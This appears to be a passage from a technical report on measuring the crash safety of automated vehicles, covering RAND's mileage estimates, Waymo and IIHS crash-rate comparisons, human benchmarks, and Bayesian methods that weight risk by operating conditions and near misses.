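*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

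Even a very good system could easily fail this test. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Passing shows only that the system is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a system with a 20% lower death rate is better than human drivers.

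The website Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The objection is sound, since deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it makes only a small difference. By the website's figures, there are about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes, so counting crashes would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

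Waymo's driverless mileage is now close to RAND's figure, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small to show a significant difference. A rough calculation supports this. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would bring 3.3 deaths on average, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-six chance of at most one death.

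### Why fewer injuries need not mean fewer deaths

Analysts can estimate the rate of minor crashes much sooner because they are much more common. Kalra and Paddock put the human rates at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that it matches the human injury rate, a fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, which their hundred cars could do in two months. For the crash rate, it would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take them one month.

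The death rate can't be safely inferred from the injury rate, because the two may not fall together. Suppose an ADS has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 377 for human drivers, but it fails to detect people lying in the road and kills two of them over that distance. Human drivers would cause about one death, so the ADS would be about twice as deadly even though it injured far fewer people. The fault would add only two crashes to the other 67, which is much too small a change to notice.

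The reduction also depends on the type of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Because these types of crash aren't equally deadly, a single percentage for all injury crashes doesn't apply to deaths. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone are a closer guide to the risk of death. Waymo's fleet had about three of these, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

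### The human benchmark

The expected 58 crashes come from a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. Much of the disagreement about crash studies concerns this benchmark.

Human crash rates vary widely from place to place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where it operates, and 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing both fleets with a single national average would make the cars look too safe in Phoenix and too dangerous in San Francisco. Crash rates also differ within a city. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe an automated fleet in San Francisco that at first tested in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After it opened as a commercial service, it drove more in dense areas, and the human benchmark for the fleet rose to over 30% above the county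 rate. An analyst who kept using the county average would have blamed the software for crashes that came from busier streets. Waymo therefore weights human crash rates by how many miles its own cars drive in each area.

The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

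Analysts also have to count crashes the same way for the fleet and for human drivers. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look over 70% worse if it were compared with 1.9.

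Crash definitions are harder to match. US companies must report automated-driving crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and for years this included minor scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that are more serious. Waymo uses an estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the benchmark for injury crashes from about 2.6 to 3.8 per million miles. The main finding doesn't depend on this correction, since without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

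For minor damage, the correction could matter much more. Waymo puts the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, so an analyst would have to multiply the police count by either 2.5 or 3.3. This discrepancy is a good reason to concentrate on injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, its estimates of how much it reduces such crashes are slightly too low.

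The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a system could beat it and still be worse than a sober person in a new car. Insurance claims can show how much the age of the car matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

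### Waymo's studies and the IIHS study

Waymo's own researchers wrote the most recent peer-reviewed study that the company cites for its method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers. Waymo has since applied the method to almost five times the mileage. Outsiders can download the list of crashes and check it against the federal reports, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

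The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, published a separate comparison in July 2026. US insurers finance the institute (Claims Journal, *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes*, 2020). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took automated-vehicle crashes from federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and human-driver crashes from state police databases. They removed crashes from the automated side instead of raising the human figures. To choose which to remove, they read the written description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

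IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, of which the researchers judged 22% serious enough to count. Waymo's cars had 89 of these, including 64 over about 50 million driverless miles. The driverless cars' rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same four cities and years, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

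The table below compares these results with Waymo's current data. The Waymo crash counts in that data, the expected counts and the intervals were calculated from the published figures. The calculations use the Poisson model and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Source | Outcome | Driverless crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
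| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Crash serious enough to report to police | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59–75% |

Random variation in the human crash figures hardly affects these intervals, because human drivers covered billions of miles. The intervals do not account for errors in matching the human data to the automated fleet's data.

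The IIHS result depends on which crashes the readers kept. In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model judge the federal reports by a written version of the reasonable-person standard. On the same kinds of crashes, the model kept 26.8%, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, the reduction would be 60% instead of 68%. The 68% could also be too low, because many people don't report crashes that they should. Comparing the crashes a reasonable person would report with the crashes people did report may therefore make human drivers look better than they are.

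The San Francisco estimates show how much the method can matter. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in deciding which crashes count as police-reportable. Waymo's data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, but the gap is large enough that neither figure should be taken as precise. The studies agree much more closely on injury crashes across all their cities, with reductions of 81% and 82%.

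After removing hundreds of duplicate records from the federal crash data, IIHS researchers had to exclude another quarter of the reports because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no real crash. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for two other robotaxi companies, Cruise (50 police-reportable crashes) and Zoox (10). In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for one up-to-date record per crash and for monthly mileage by location from every company. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

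### A reanalysis without mileage

Because mileage data were missing, Jang calculated the share of crashes of each type instead. This method includes every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. For example, a fleet could have a small share of its crashes at intersections because it has many elsewhere.

Jang compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, focusing on cars in driverless operation. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share for human drivers. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

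This fits the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Those reductions imply that Waymo's cars rear-end another vehicle about 15 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended. The agreement is encouraging, though both studies draw on the same federal reports.

The companies write the descriptions in those reports, so any study that relies on them may be biased. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, given only the company's description, classified just 7 of them the same way. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end comparison. IIHS's human readers may have been harder to mislead, but they worked from the same descriptions.

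Jang also found that the car was empty in about half of the driverless crashes. Having nobody inside to injure accounted for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that caused an injury. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars probably don't explain most of the improvement. But some of the benefit could disappear if the cars carried passengers more often, even if they drove just as well.

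### Comparisons that mix roads, cars and crashes

A company that sells driver assistance can report a large reduction in crashes even if its system doesn't improve safety. Suppose its customers use the system mostly on freeways, in new cars, and the company counts only crashes in which an airbag deployed. It reports 0.5 crashes per million miles and compares this with the national average of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, which includes city streets, old cars and crashes without airbag deployment. The system appears to prevent 85% of crashes, but the same customers might have had 0.5 airbag crashes per million miles on the same roads with the system switched off.

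A fair comparison would use similar cars on the same roads, with and without assistance, and count the same types of crashes. Even then, the result would describe the driver and the system together. IIHS researcher Cicchino said there was no clear evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving*.

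Independent researchers can make similar mistakes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several jurisdictions by 23.4 million automated miles driven in California alone, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. That looks comparable to a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the incidents include near misses and software anomalies, and the mileage excludes driving outside California. The paper urges caution about the comparison.

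### New software and new cities

Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its past fleet injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have in the same places, but they are much weaker evidence about the safety of its current software.

Waymo combines all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Combining them can hide a recent change in the crash rate. According to Waymo, the fleet had driven about 221 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. It added about 51 million in the next three months. If the injury-crash rate had been steady at 0.67 per million miles through March, and a new version had then doubled it for the whole quarter, the reduction over all miles would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

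Looking at the quarter separately would reveal the problem, with 68 injury crashes instead of the expected 34, but by then people would already have been hurt. After two weeks, or about 8 million miles, the company would expect five injury crashes at the old rate and eleven at the doubled rate. If it investigated only when it reached ten injury crashes, it would miss the doubling more than one time in three. The IIHS study is even less current, since more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after the period it covers.

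When a fleet starts driving in a new city, there is little local evidence about its crash rate. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. But the zero-event upper bound is 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22, so Atlanta's record alone cannot show that the cars are safer there. In Los Angeles, where the fleet had no such crash in 67 million miles, the upper bound is 0.04, which is below the benchmark of 0.15.

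Results from other cities make a good record in Atlanta more plausible, to the extent that its streets are similar. None of the cities in Waymo's data has appreciable snowfall, so the same reasoning is much weaker for a city with harsh winters.

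## How operating conditions change the estimate

A fleet's crash rate depends on where and when the cars drive as well as on how well they drive. Before analysts can apply results from Phoenix or Los Angeles to a snowier city, they have to separate the two. They divide the ODD into operating conditions, such as urban driving in rain, and treat each condition as having a single risk per mile. The share of driving in each condition makes up the operational profile. The fleet's risk is then a weighted sum:

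risk per mile = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p₁ is the share of miles driven in condition 1, r₁ is the risk per mile in that condition, and so on.

A fleet's estimated crash rate can fall because the software has improved or because the cars have moved to easier roads. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, show how large the effect of location can be. People who split their driving evenly between the two cities would average 4.33. If they later did 80% of it in Phoenix, their average would drop by a third, to 2.90, without anyone driving better. Even if their crash rate also rose by 10% in each city, their average would still fall, to 3.19.

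An analyst can remove the effect of the move by applying the new rates to the old shares. The worsened rates, 2.15 and 7.38, average 4.76 when weighted equally, which is the correct 10% rise from 4.33. The analyst needs the miles and crashes for each city for this, so the check is impossible if a company publishes only totals.

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) calls a method a "black box" if it uses one rate for all miles. Using one rate implies that the risk is the same in every condition, which Popov considers clearly implausible. The rate may still work if future driving resembles past driving, but Popov argues that this assumption is hard to justify and even harder to enforce.

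### Testing again after the profile changes

A manufacturer that tests its software before release has to guess how customers will use it. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, propose correcting this guess with data from the whole fleet. They sort driving into classes by features such as the planned path and speed, and each car reports how often it encounters each class. A server adds the new counts to the old ones and updates the usage profile, which is each class's share of the total. They pool the counts from all cars because, with many classes, a single car would take a long time to produce a usable profile.

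The server then recalculates the risk:

risk = sum over all events e and classes i of λₑ × εₑ × pᵢ / (2 + tₑᵢ)

In this formula, e is a critical event such as a tyre blowout, λₑ is how likely that event is, and εₑ is how severe the result would be if the car failed to handle it. The symbol pᵢ is the share of driving in class i, and tₑᵢ is the number of tests of event e in class i, all of which the car has passed.

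The term 1/(2 + t) estimates the chance that the car will fail next time. It comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With no tests, the estimate is 1/2. After 998 successful tests and no failures, it is 1 in 1,000. The estimate therefore reflects how little engineers know about a class as much as how dangerous the class is.

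Suppose a manufacturer simulates a blowout about 7,500 times on gentle curves and 2,500 times on sharp bends, and the car passes every test. In its first city, 90% of driving is on gentle curves and the rest is on sharp bends, so the estimated chance of failing to handle a blowout is 0.9/7,500 + 0.1/2,500, or 1.6 in 10,000. Half the fleet's driving then moves to a city where 90% of driving is on sharp bends. The fleet's driving is now split evenly between gentle curves and sharp bends, and the estimate rises to 2.7 in 10,000. About 2,900 more successful tests on sharp bends would bring the estimate back to 1.6 in 10,000, while the same number on gentle curves would lower it only to 2.5.

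The original split of 7,500 to 2,500 follows from a formula that Haensel and colleagues derive for dividing a fixed number of tests between classes. The number of tests in each class should be roughly proportional to the square root of its share of driving. Gentle curves are nine times as common as sharp bends in the first city, so they get three times as many tests.

### The two-city simulation

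Haensel and colleagues had no fleet, so they simulated cars driving more than 6,334 kilometres on street maps of Lübeck in Germany and Chandigarh in India. They grouped the driving into 200 classes and used a tyre blowout as the critical event. To imitate an expanding fleet, they first drew samples only from Lübeck, then gradually raised Chandigarh's share to half.

While the samples came from Lübeck, the manufacturer needed almost no new tests to keep the estimated risk under its limit. It needed many more as the profile changed, and fewer again once the profile settled. Without new tests, the estimated risk drifted upwards. Adding 200 tests to the original 1.8 million made a visible difference, because they covered classes that had become more common. But a fixed number of tests can't guarantee that the risk stays under the limit, so Haensel and colleagues also tried adding more whenever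 the estimate went over it. This combination kept the risk lower and corrected sudden rises faster.

Haensel and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10,000 is confusing. They assume a blowout in at most one of every 3.3 million planning steps, so if the limit applied to the combined chance of a blowout and a failure to handle it, an untested car would already meet it. The 1.8 million tests fit better if the limit covers only the chance of failing after a blowout. With 200 equally common classes, meeting that limit would take about 10,000 tests in each, or two million in total.

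Passing more tests lowers the estimate by showing that engineers had less reason to worry than they thought, but it doesn't make the car safer. A failed test could lead to a real improvement, but the formula covers only passed tests. The simulated cars drove alone in static surroundings, so the cities differed in their streets but not their traffic. The evaluation shows that the method can detect a change of profile and direct tests accordingly, but it is weak evidence of how much more dangerous a real fleet would become in Chandigarh.

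Pooling the profile also hides differences between cities. In the blowout example, the extra tests on sharp bends bring the pooled estimate back to 1.6 in 10,000, the average of 1.4 in the first city and 1.8 in the second. If the limit is 1.6, the fleet meets it even though the cars in the second city exceed it. Old data can also delay the warning, because after ten million reports from the first city, a million from the second make up only 9% of the profile. Haensel and colleagues suggest giving newer data more weight, but leave this to future work.

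### Fleet data for risk, each car's own data for its profile

A car's own profile can differ from the fleet's even within one city. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, therefore proposes estimating each car's risk separately. Every car counts its miles and accidents in each operating condition and sends the counts to the manufacturer. The manufacturer adds them up, estimates the risk in each condition, and sends the results back. Each car then weights these risks by its own profile.

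It makes sense to use data from many cars to estimate the risk in each driving condition, and each car's own records to estimate how often it drives in that condition. A single car quickly collects data about where it drives but almost none about its crash risk. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a car that drives 10,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about every 150 years. Cars with the same software can pool their data about a condition, but a commuter's motorway miles don't show how often a neighbour drives in town.

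To represent the uncertainty about the risk in each condition, Popov uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability. It has two parameters, which work like counts of accidents and of miles without one. A starting distribution of Beta(2, 299), for example, treats the condition as if cars had already driven 301 miles in it and had two accidents. Popov then adds the fleet's new counts:

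mean risk = (earlier accidents + new accidents) / (earlier miles + new miles)

Popov models the profile with a Dirichlet distribution, which does the same for several shares that must add up to 100%. The starting profile acts like a set of earlier miles sorted by condition, and each new mile adds one to the count for its condition. Accidents do not affect the profile.

Popov combines the share of each operating condition with the risk in that condition to get a full distribution of the car's risk. This gives, for instance, the probability that the true risk exceeds a limit. The mean is easier to calculate because it is the sum, over all conditions, of the mean share times the mean risk.

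Popov's preliminary calculations suggest that the data traffic would be small, at most a few kilobytes a minute for each car. With separate risk estimates, a manufacturer could warn or recall only the cars whose driving puts them over a safety limit, instead of the whole fleet.

### An example with five cars

Popov illustrates the method with five vehicles that each drive 100 miles across five conditions. In one version, vehicle 3 has one accident in condition 1 and one in condition 2, and the other vehicles have none. All five start with the same profile, in which 10% of driving is in condition 1, the most dangerous. Vehicle 1 drives 7 of its miles in that condition, and vehicle 3 drives 45.

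The table gives the risks before and after the update, calculated from Popov's starting distributions and counts, along with the updated profiles.

| Condition | Mean risk per mile before | Fleet miles | Fleet accidents | Mean risk per mile after | Share of driving, vehicle 1 | Share of driving, vehicle 3 | Share of driving, fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 127 | 1 | 0.0070 | 8.5% | 27.5% | 22.8% |
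| 2 | 0.0025 | 123 | 1 | 0.0032 | 9.5% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 109 | 0 | 0.0012 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 76 | 0 | 0.0019 | 30.0% | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 65 | 0 | 0.0021 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% |

Vehicle 3's share in condition 1 is 27.5% instead of 45% because the starting profile counts as 100 earlier miles, 10 of them in condition 1. Adding the 100 new miles, 45 of them in condition 1, gives 55 out of 200.

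Multiplying each share by the updated risk and adding the results gives about 0.0022 accidents per mile for vehicle 1, 0.0034 for vehicle 3 and 0.0032 for the fleet. Vehicle 3 is therefore over 50% riskier than vehicle 1, although both run the same software and the calculation uses the same estimates for each condition. If the safety limit were 0.0033, the fleet would meet it, but vehicle 3 would exceed it.

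Popov also considers the same driving without any accidents. The estimated risk then falls in every condition, but the fleet's overall risk rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025 because the cars drove a quarter of their miles in condition 1, compared with only a tenth in the starting profile. Popov (2026) points out in the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that a black-box method would not show this increase. Such a method uses only miles and accidents, so its risk estimate can only fall after 500 miles without an accident.

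### Did the fleet's estimates become more optimistic?

After the two accidents, the mean of the manufacturer's estimate is higher than at the start in both conditions. It rises from 2/301 to 3/428, or by 5%, in condition 1 and from 2/802 to 3/925, or by 30%, in condition 2. Popov writes that the estimates become more optimistic, but these increases make them less so.

Elsewhere in the paper, Popov calls an estimate more optimistic if it gives less probability to very high risks. By that standard, the claim holds for condition 1 but not for condition 2. In condition 1, the 95th percentile of the estimated risk falls from 0.0157 to 0.0147 because the additional miles reduce uncertainty. In condition 2, it rises from 0.0059 to 0.0068.

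Popov argues that a fleet average can mask one car's accidents. This happens here even though the means rise. Using only vehicle 3's own data would raise its estimated risk in condition 1 from 0.0070 to 0.0087, and its estimated overall risk from 0.0034 to 0.0040.

This smoothing may not hide anything important. The method assumes that all five cars have the same risk in condition 1. If they do, the fleet's estimate is better because it uses 127 new miles instead of 45. The smoothing does harm if vehicle 3 differs from the others, for instance because its lidar is misaligned. To find such a car, the manufacturer would have to compare cars within each condition as well as add up their counts.

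The example's accident rates are also far higher than those of real robotaxis. Its fleet rate of 0.0032 accidents per mile, or one about every 310 miles, is almost 5,000 times Waymo's rate of injury crashes. At realistic rates, two accidents in 500 miles would be extraordinary, and manufacturers would need millions of miles in each condition to learn much about its risk.

Popov looked for field data to test the method but found none suitable. The method needs the miles driven in each condition as well as the accidents, and the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany don't seem to contain enough detail. Even the monthly mileage by location that IIHS has asked companies to publish wouldn't show how much of the driving was in rain. The paper therefore shows what the calculation can do, but not whether its predictions would be accurate for a real fleet.

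### Misclassified miles and mixed conditions

The method relies on cars to identify the condition they are driving in. Suppose a fleet has 9 crashes in nine million miles on dry roads and 10 crashes in one million miles in rain. If the cars record 30% of the rainy miles, and the crashes on them, as dry, the data will contain 7 crashes in 0.7 million rainy miles and 12 in 9.3 million dry miles. The estimate of total risk is still correct at 1.9 crashes per million miles, because the errors in the profile and in the risks cancel out.

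The errors no longer cancel when the fleet moves to another city. If half the driving there is in rain, the cars would identify only 35% of all driving as rainy, and the manufacturer would expect 4.3 crashes per million miles when the true figure would be 5.5. An accurate total in the first city therefore doesn't show that the cars classify conditions well.

Popov acknowledges the problem and replies that the model could, in principle, allow for such errors, but leaves this for later. The method also excludes driving outside the ODD. If a car fails to detect that it has left its ODD, it assigns those miles and accidents to a condition inside the ODD. In the keynote, Popov calls detecting this reliably a serious technical problem in itself.

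Even if every mile is classified correctly, the estimate can be wrong when a condition is too broad. "Urban rain", for example, includes both drizzle and downpours. If the risk is 2 crashes per million miles in drizzle and 50 in downpours, and downpours account for 10% of rainy miles, the average risk in rain is 6.8. In a city where half the rainy miles are in downpours, it is 26. A manufacturer that used 6.8 for that city would underestimate the risk in rain almost fourfold.

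Analysts could define operating conditions more narrowly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of driving through a signalised urban intersection on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one software version. In the paper's sample log, a car moves from this set of conditions to the neighbouring one when its speed rises from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second, and returns when its speed drops back.

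Narrowly defined conditions have too few crashes to give useful estimates. Five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three of traffic make 180 combinations. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes were spread evenly, each combination would have about one. Manufacturers therefore have to compromise. They can keep a condition separate when they have good reason to expect a different risk, such as in snow, and combine conditions when the difference in risk is small.

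Combining different kinds of failure causes a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can intervene when the driving software plans something dangerous. If the log records only that the monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, those errors may be needless interventions or missed dangers. They show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

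### Risks that rise together

Popov assumes that learning about the risk in one condition does not change the estimate for any other. This lets the manufacturer update each condition separately, but a single fault may appear in several conditions. If the software reacts too slowly to cyclists, it will probably do so in both rain and sunshine. An accident in rain should then raise the estimate for sunshine, but in the basic model it does not.

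Popov concedes that the assumption that the risks are independent may be hard to justify. In an appendix, he links them with a copula, a function that makes random quantities vary together without changing their individual distributions. In the example with five conditions, raising the correlation from zero to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance of the overall risk at the start, so its standard deviation about doubles. With a fixed profile, the mean stays the same but very high risks become more likely, so a manufacturer that assumed independence would be overconfident.

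Nobody knows which correlation to use. Popov notes that it concerns beliefs about unknown risks, which analysts can't observe directly as they can share prices. He considers it premature to build any particular correlation into the method, but suggests that manufacturers or owners could choose a higher one to be more cautious. A choice based on known faults would be easier to defend. For example, analysts could check how often a fault that engineers found in one condition also occurred in others.

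The Dirichlet distribution also treats each mile as an independent draw from the profile, but a car on a motorway will probably still be there a mile later. A hundred miles from one motorway trip are therefore weaker evidence of the car's usual driving than a hundred miles from different days. The distribution is also slow to adjust to a new season. If a car has driven 10,000 miles without snow, its first 500 snowy miles raise the estimated share of snowy miles to less than 5%, even if it now drives in snow every day.

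Popov agrees that the Dirichlet distribution may not always be suitable and suggests modelling trips as sequences of conditions instead. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), which grew out of his earlier work, takes a step towards this by extending a model of fatal accidents from a single operating condition to a set of conditions.

### Estimating the risk in a new place

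If the estimates for each condition are sound, a manufacturer can predict the risk in a region where its cars have never driven. Popov suggests estimating the region's expected profile from data on human-driven cars and combining it with the fleet's existing risk estimates. In the example with five cars, a region with half its driving in condition 1 and the rest spread evenly across the other conditions would have a predicted risk of 0.0046 accidents per mile, compared with 0.0032 for the present fleet.

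A profile of operating conditions has to show which conditions occur together. Suppose low sun affects 5% of driving in a region and children cross the road during 4% of it. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.2% of driving. But if both are common on the morning school run, the share might be 1%, five times as high. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low.

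Customers' cars could supply the missing data before any of them drive themselves. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, plan to reduce recorded drives to sequences of simple actions, such as a car overtaking, moving into the lane ahead and slowing down. A few numbers would describe each movement, so a car could send the sequence without the raw sensor data. Analysts could then estimate how often each scenario occurs, and at what speeds and distances. In 2024 this was still a research plan, and the team had not yet settled how to represent the way details like speed and distance vary together.

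A good profile doesn't help with conditions that the fleet has never encountered. Popov gives the example of polar weather, since cars driven in moderate climates provide no data about it. The same condition may also be more dangerous in a new city if lane markings are worn or cyclists behave differently there. The prediction is then wrong even if the profile is exactly right.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, ask how much earlier driving data should count when analysts are unsure that it applies. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs about the risk and calculates with the least favourable prior distribution that fits them.

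In one example, a car has driven through a city in winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios (short stretches of traffic). She is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. She holds the second belief because adverse scenarios are less common in summer, at 9% compared with 14% in winter.

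After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, about 120 summer scenarios would have raised it by the same amount. Further winter driving increases her confidence less and less, because it can't remove her doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

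The ratio of about eight to one depends on the chosen beliefs, so a manufacturer couldn't apply it to other cities. The difference in exposure makes the 90% plausible but doesn't determine it. The example also assumes that no failures have occurred, which is unrealistic for a large fleet. In his keynote, Popov says that earlier versions of conservative Bayesian inference give estimates too pessimistic to be useful after two accidents in 500 miles, but slightly more optimistic than those from his own method when there are no accidents.

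To reuse old evidence in this way, a company also needs a good reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous. A company that expands from Phoenix to a city with heavy snow doesn't have one.

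## Near misses as evidence of crash risk

A fleet that starts driving in a snowy city may go months without a serious crash there, but it will probably have near misses in its first week. If near misses rise and fall with crash risk, analysts can use them as a leading indicator and get an answer sooner. They rely on a simple relationship:

crash rate = rate of near misses × probability that a near miss ends in a crash

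Near misses here include those that become crashes. Their rate is a valid indicator of crash risk only if the probability that a near miss becomes a crash stays about the same across situations and software versions. Suppose an old version has 400 near misses per million miles, and one in 1,000 ends in a crash. A new version brakes earlier in ordinary traffic and has only 200, but it copes worse with sudden hazards, so one in 250 ends in a crash. The crash rate has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 per million miles, even though there are half as many near misses.

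Near misses can also happen in different situations from crashes. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) discusses an attempt to predict rear-end collisions from the near-collisions in the 100-car study, which recorded ordinary people's driving. The prediction was 175 times too low. Almost all the collisions had happened in slow-moving traffic and the near-collisions in free-flowing traffic, so the near-collisions provided little information about the collisions. Poor radar data also left only 29 usable near-collisions, so the difference in traffic may not explain the whole error.

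Analysts use indicators such as near misses to estimate risk without needing many crashes, but checking an indicator against crashes requires many of them. In road tests, the crashes that safety drivers prevent by taking over can partly substitute for actual crashes. Koopman and Wagner suggest tracking the ratio of near misses to these prevented crashes. If an update halves the near misses but safety drivers still have to prevent as many crashes as before, each near miss corresponds to twice as many prevented crashes as it used to.

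### Indicators that can prove a claim false

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI, whether lagging or leading, has a threshold, and a value beyond it is evidence that a particular claim in the safety case is false. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe the purpose of SPIs as checking whether the assumptions behind the safety case hold.

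For example, a safety case might claim that the car detects a pedestrian on a crosswalk too late to brake gently in at most one encounter in 10,000. The SPI is the share of late detections, and its threshold is that limit. In a month, the fleet meets 200,000 pedestrians on crosswalks and detects 38 of them late. If the claim were true, the expected number would be no more than 20, and the chance of 38 or more would be about one in 5,000. The claim is almost certainly false, although the fleet hasn't hit anyone.

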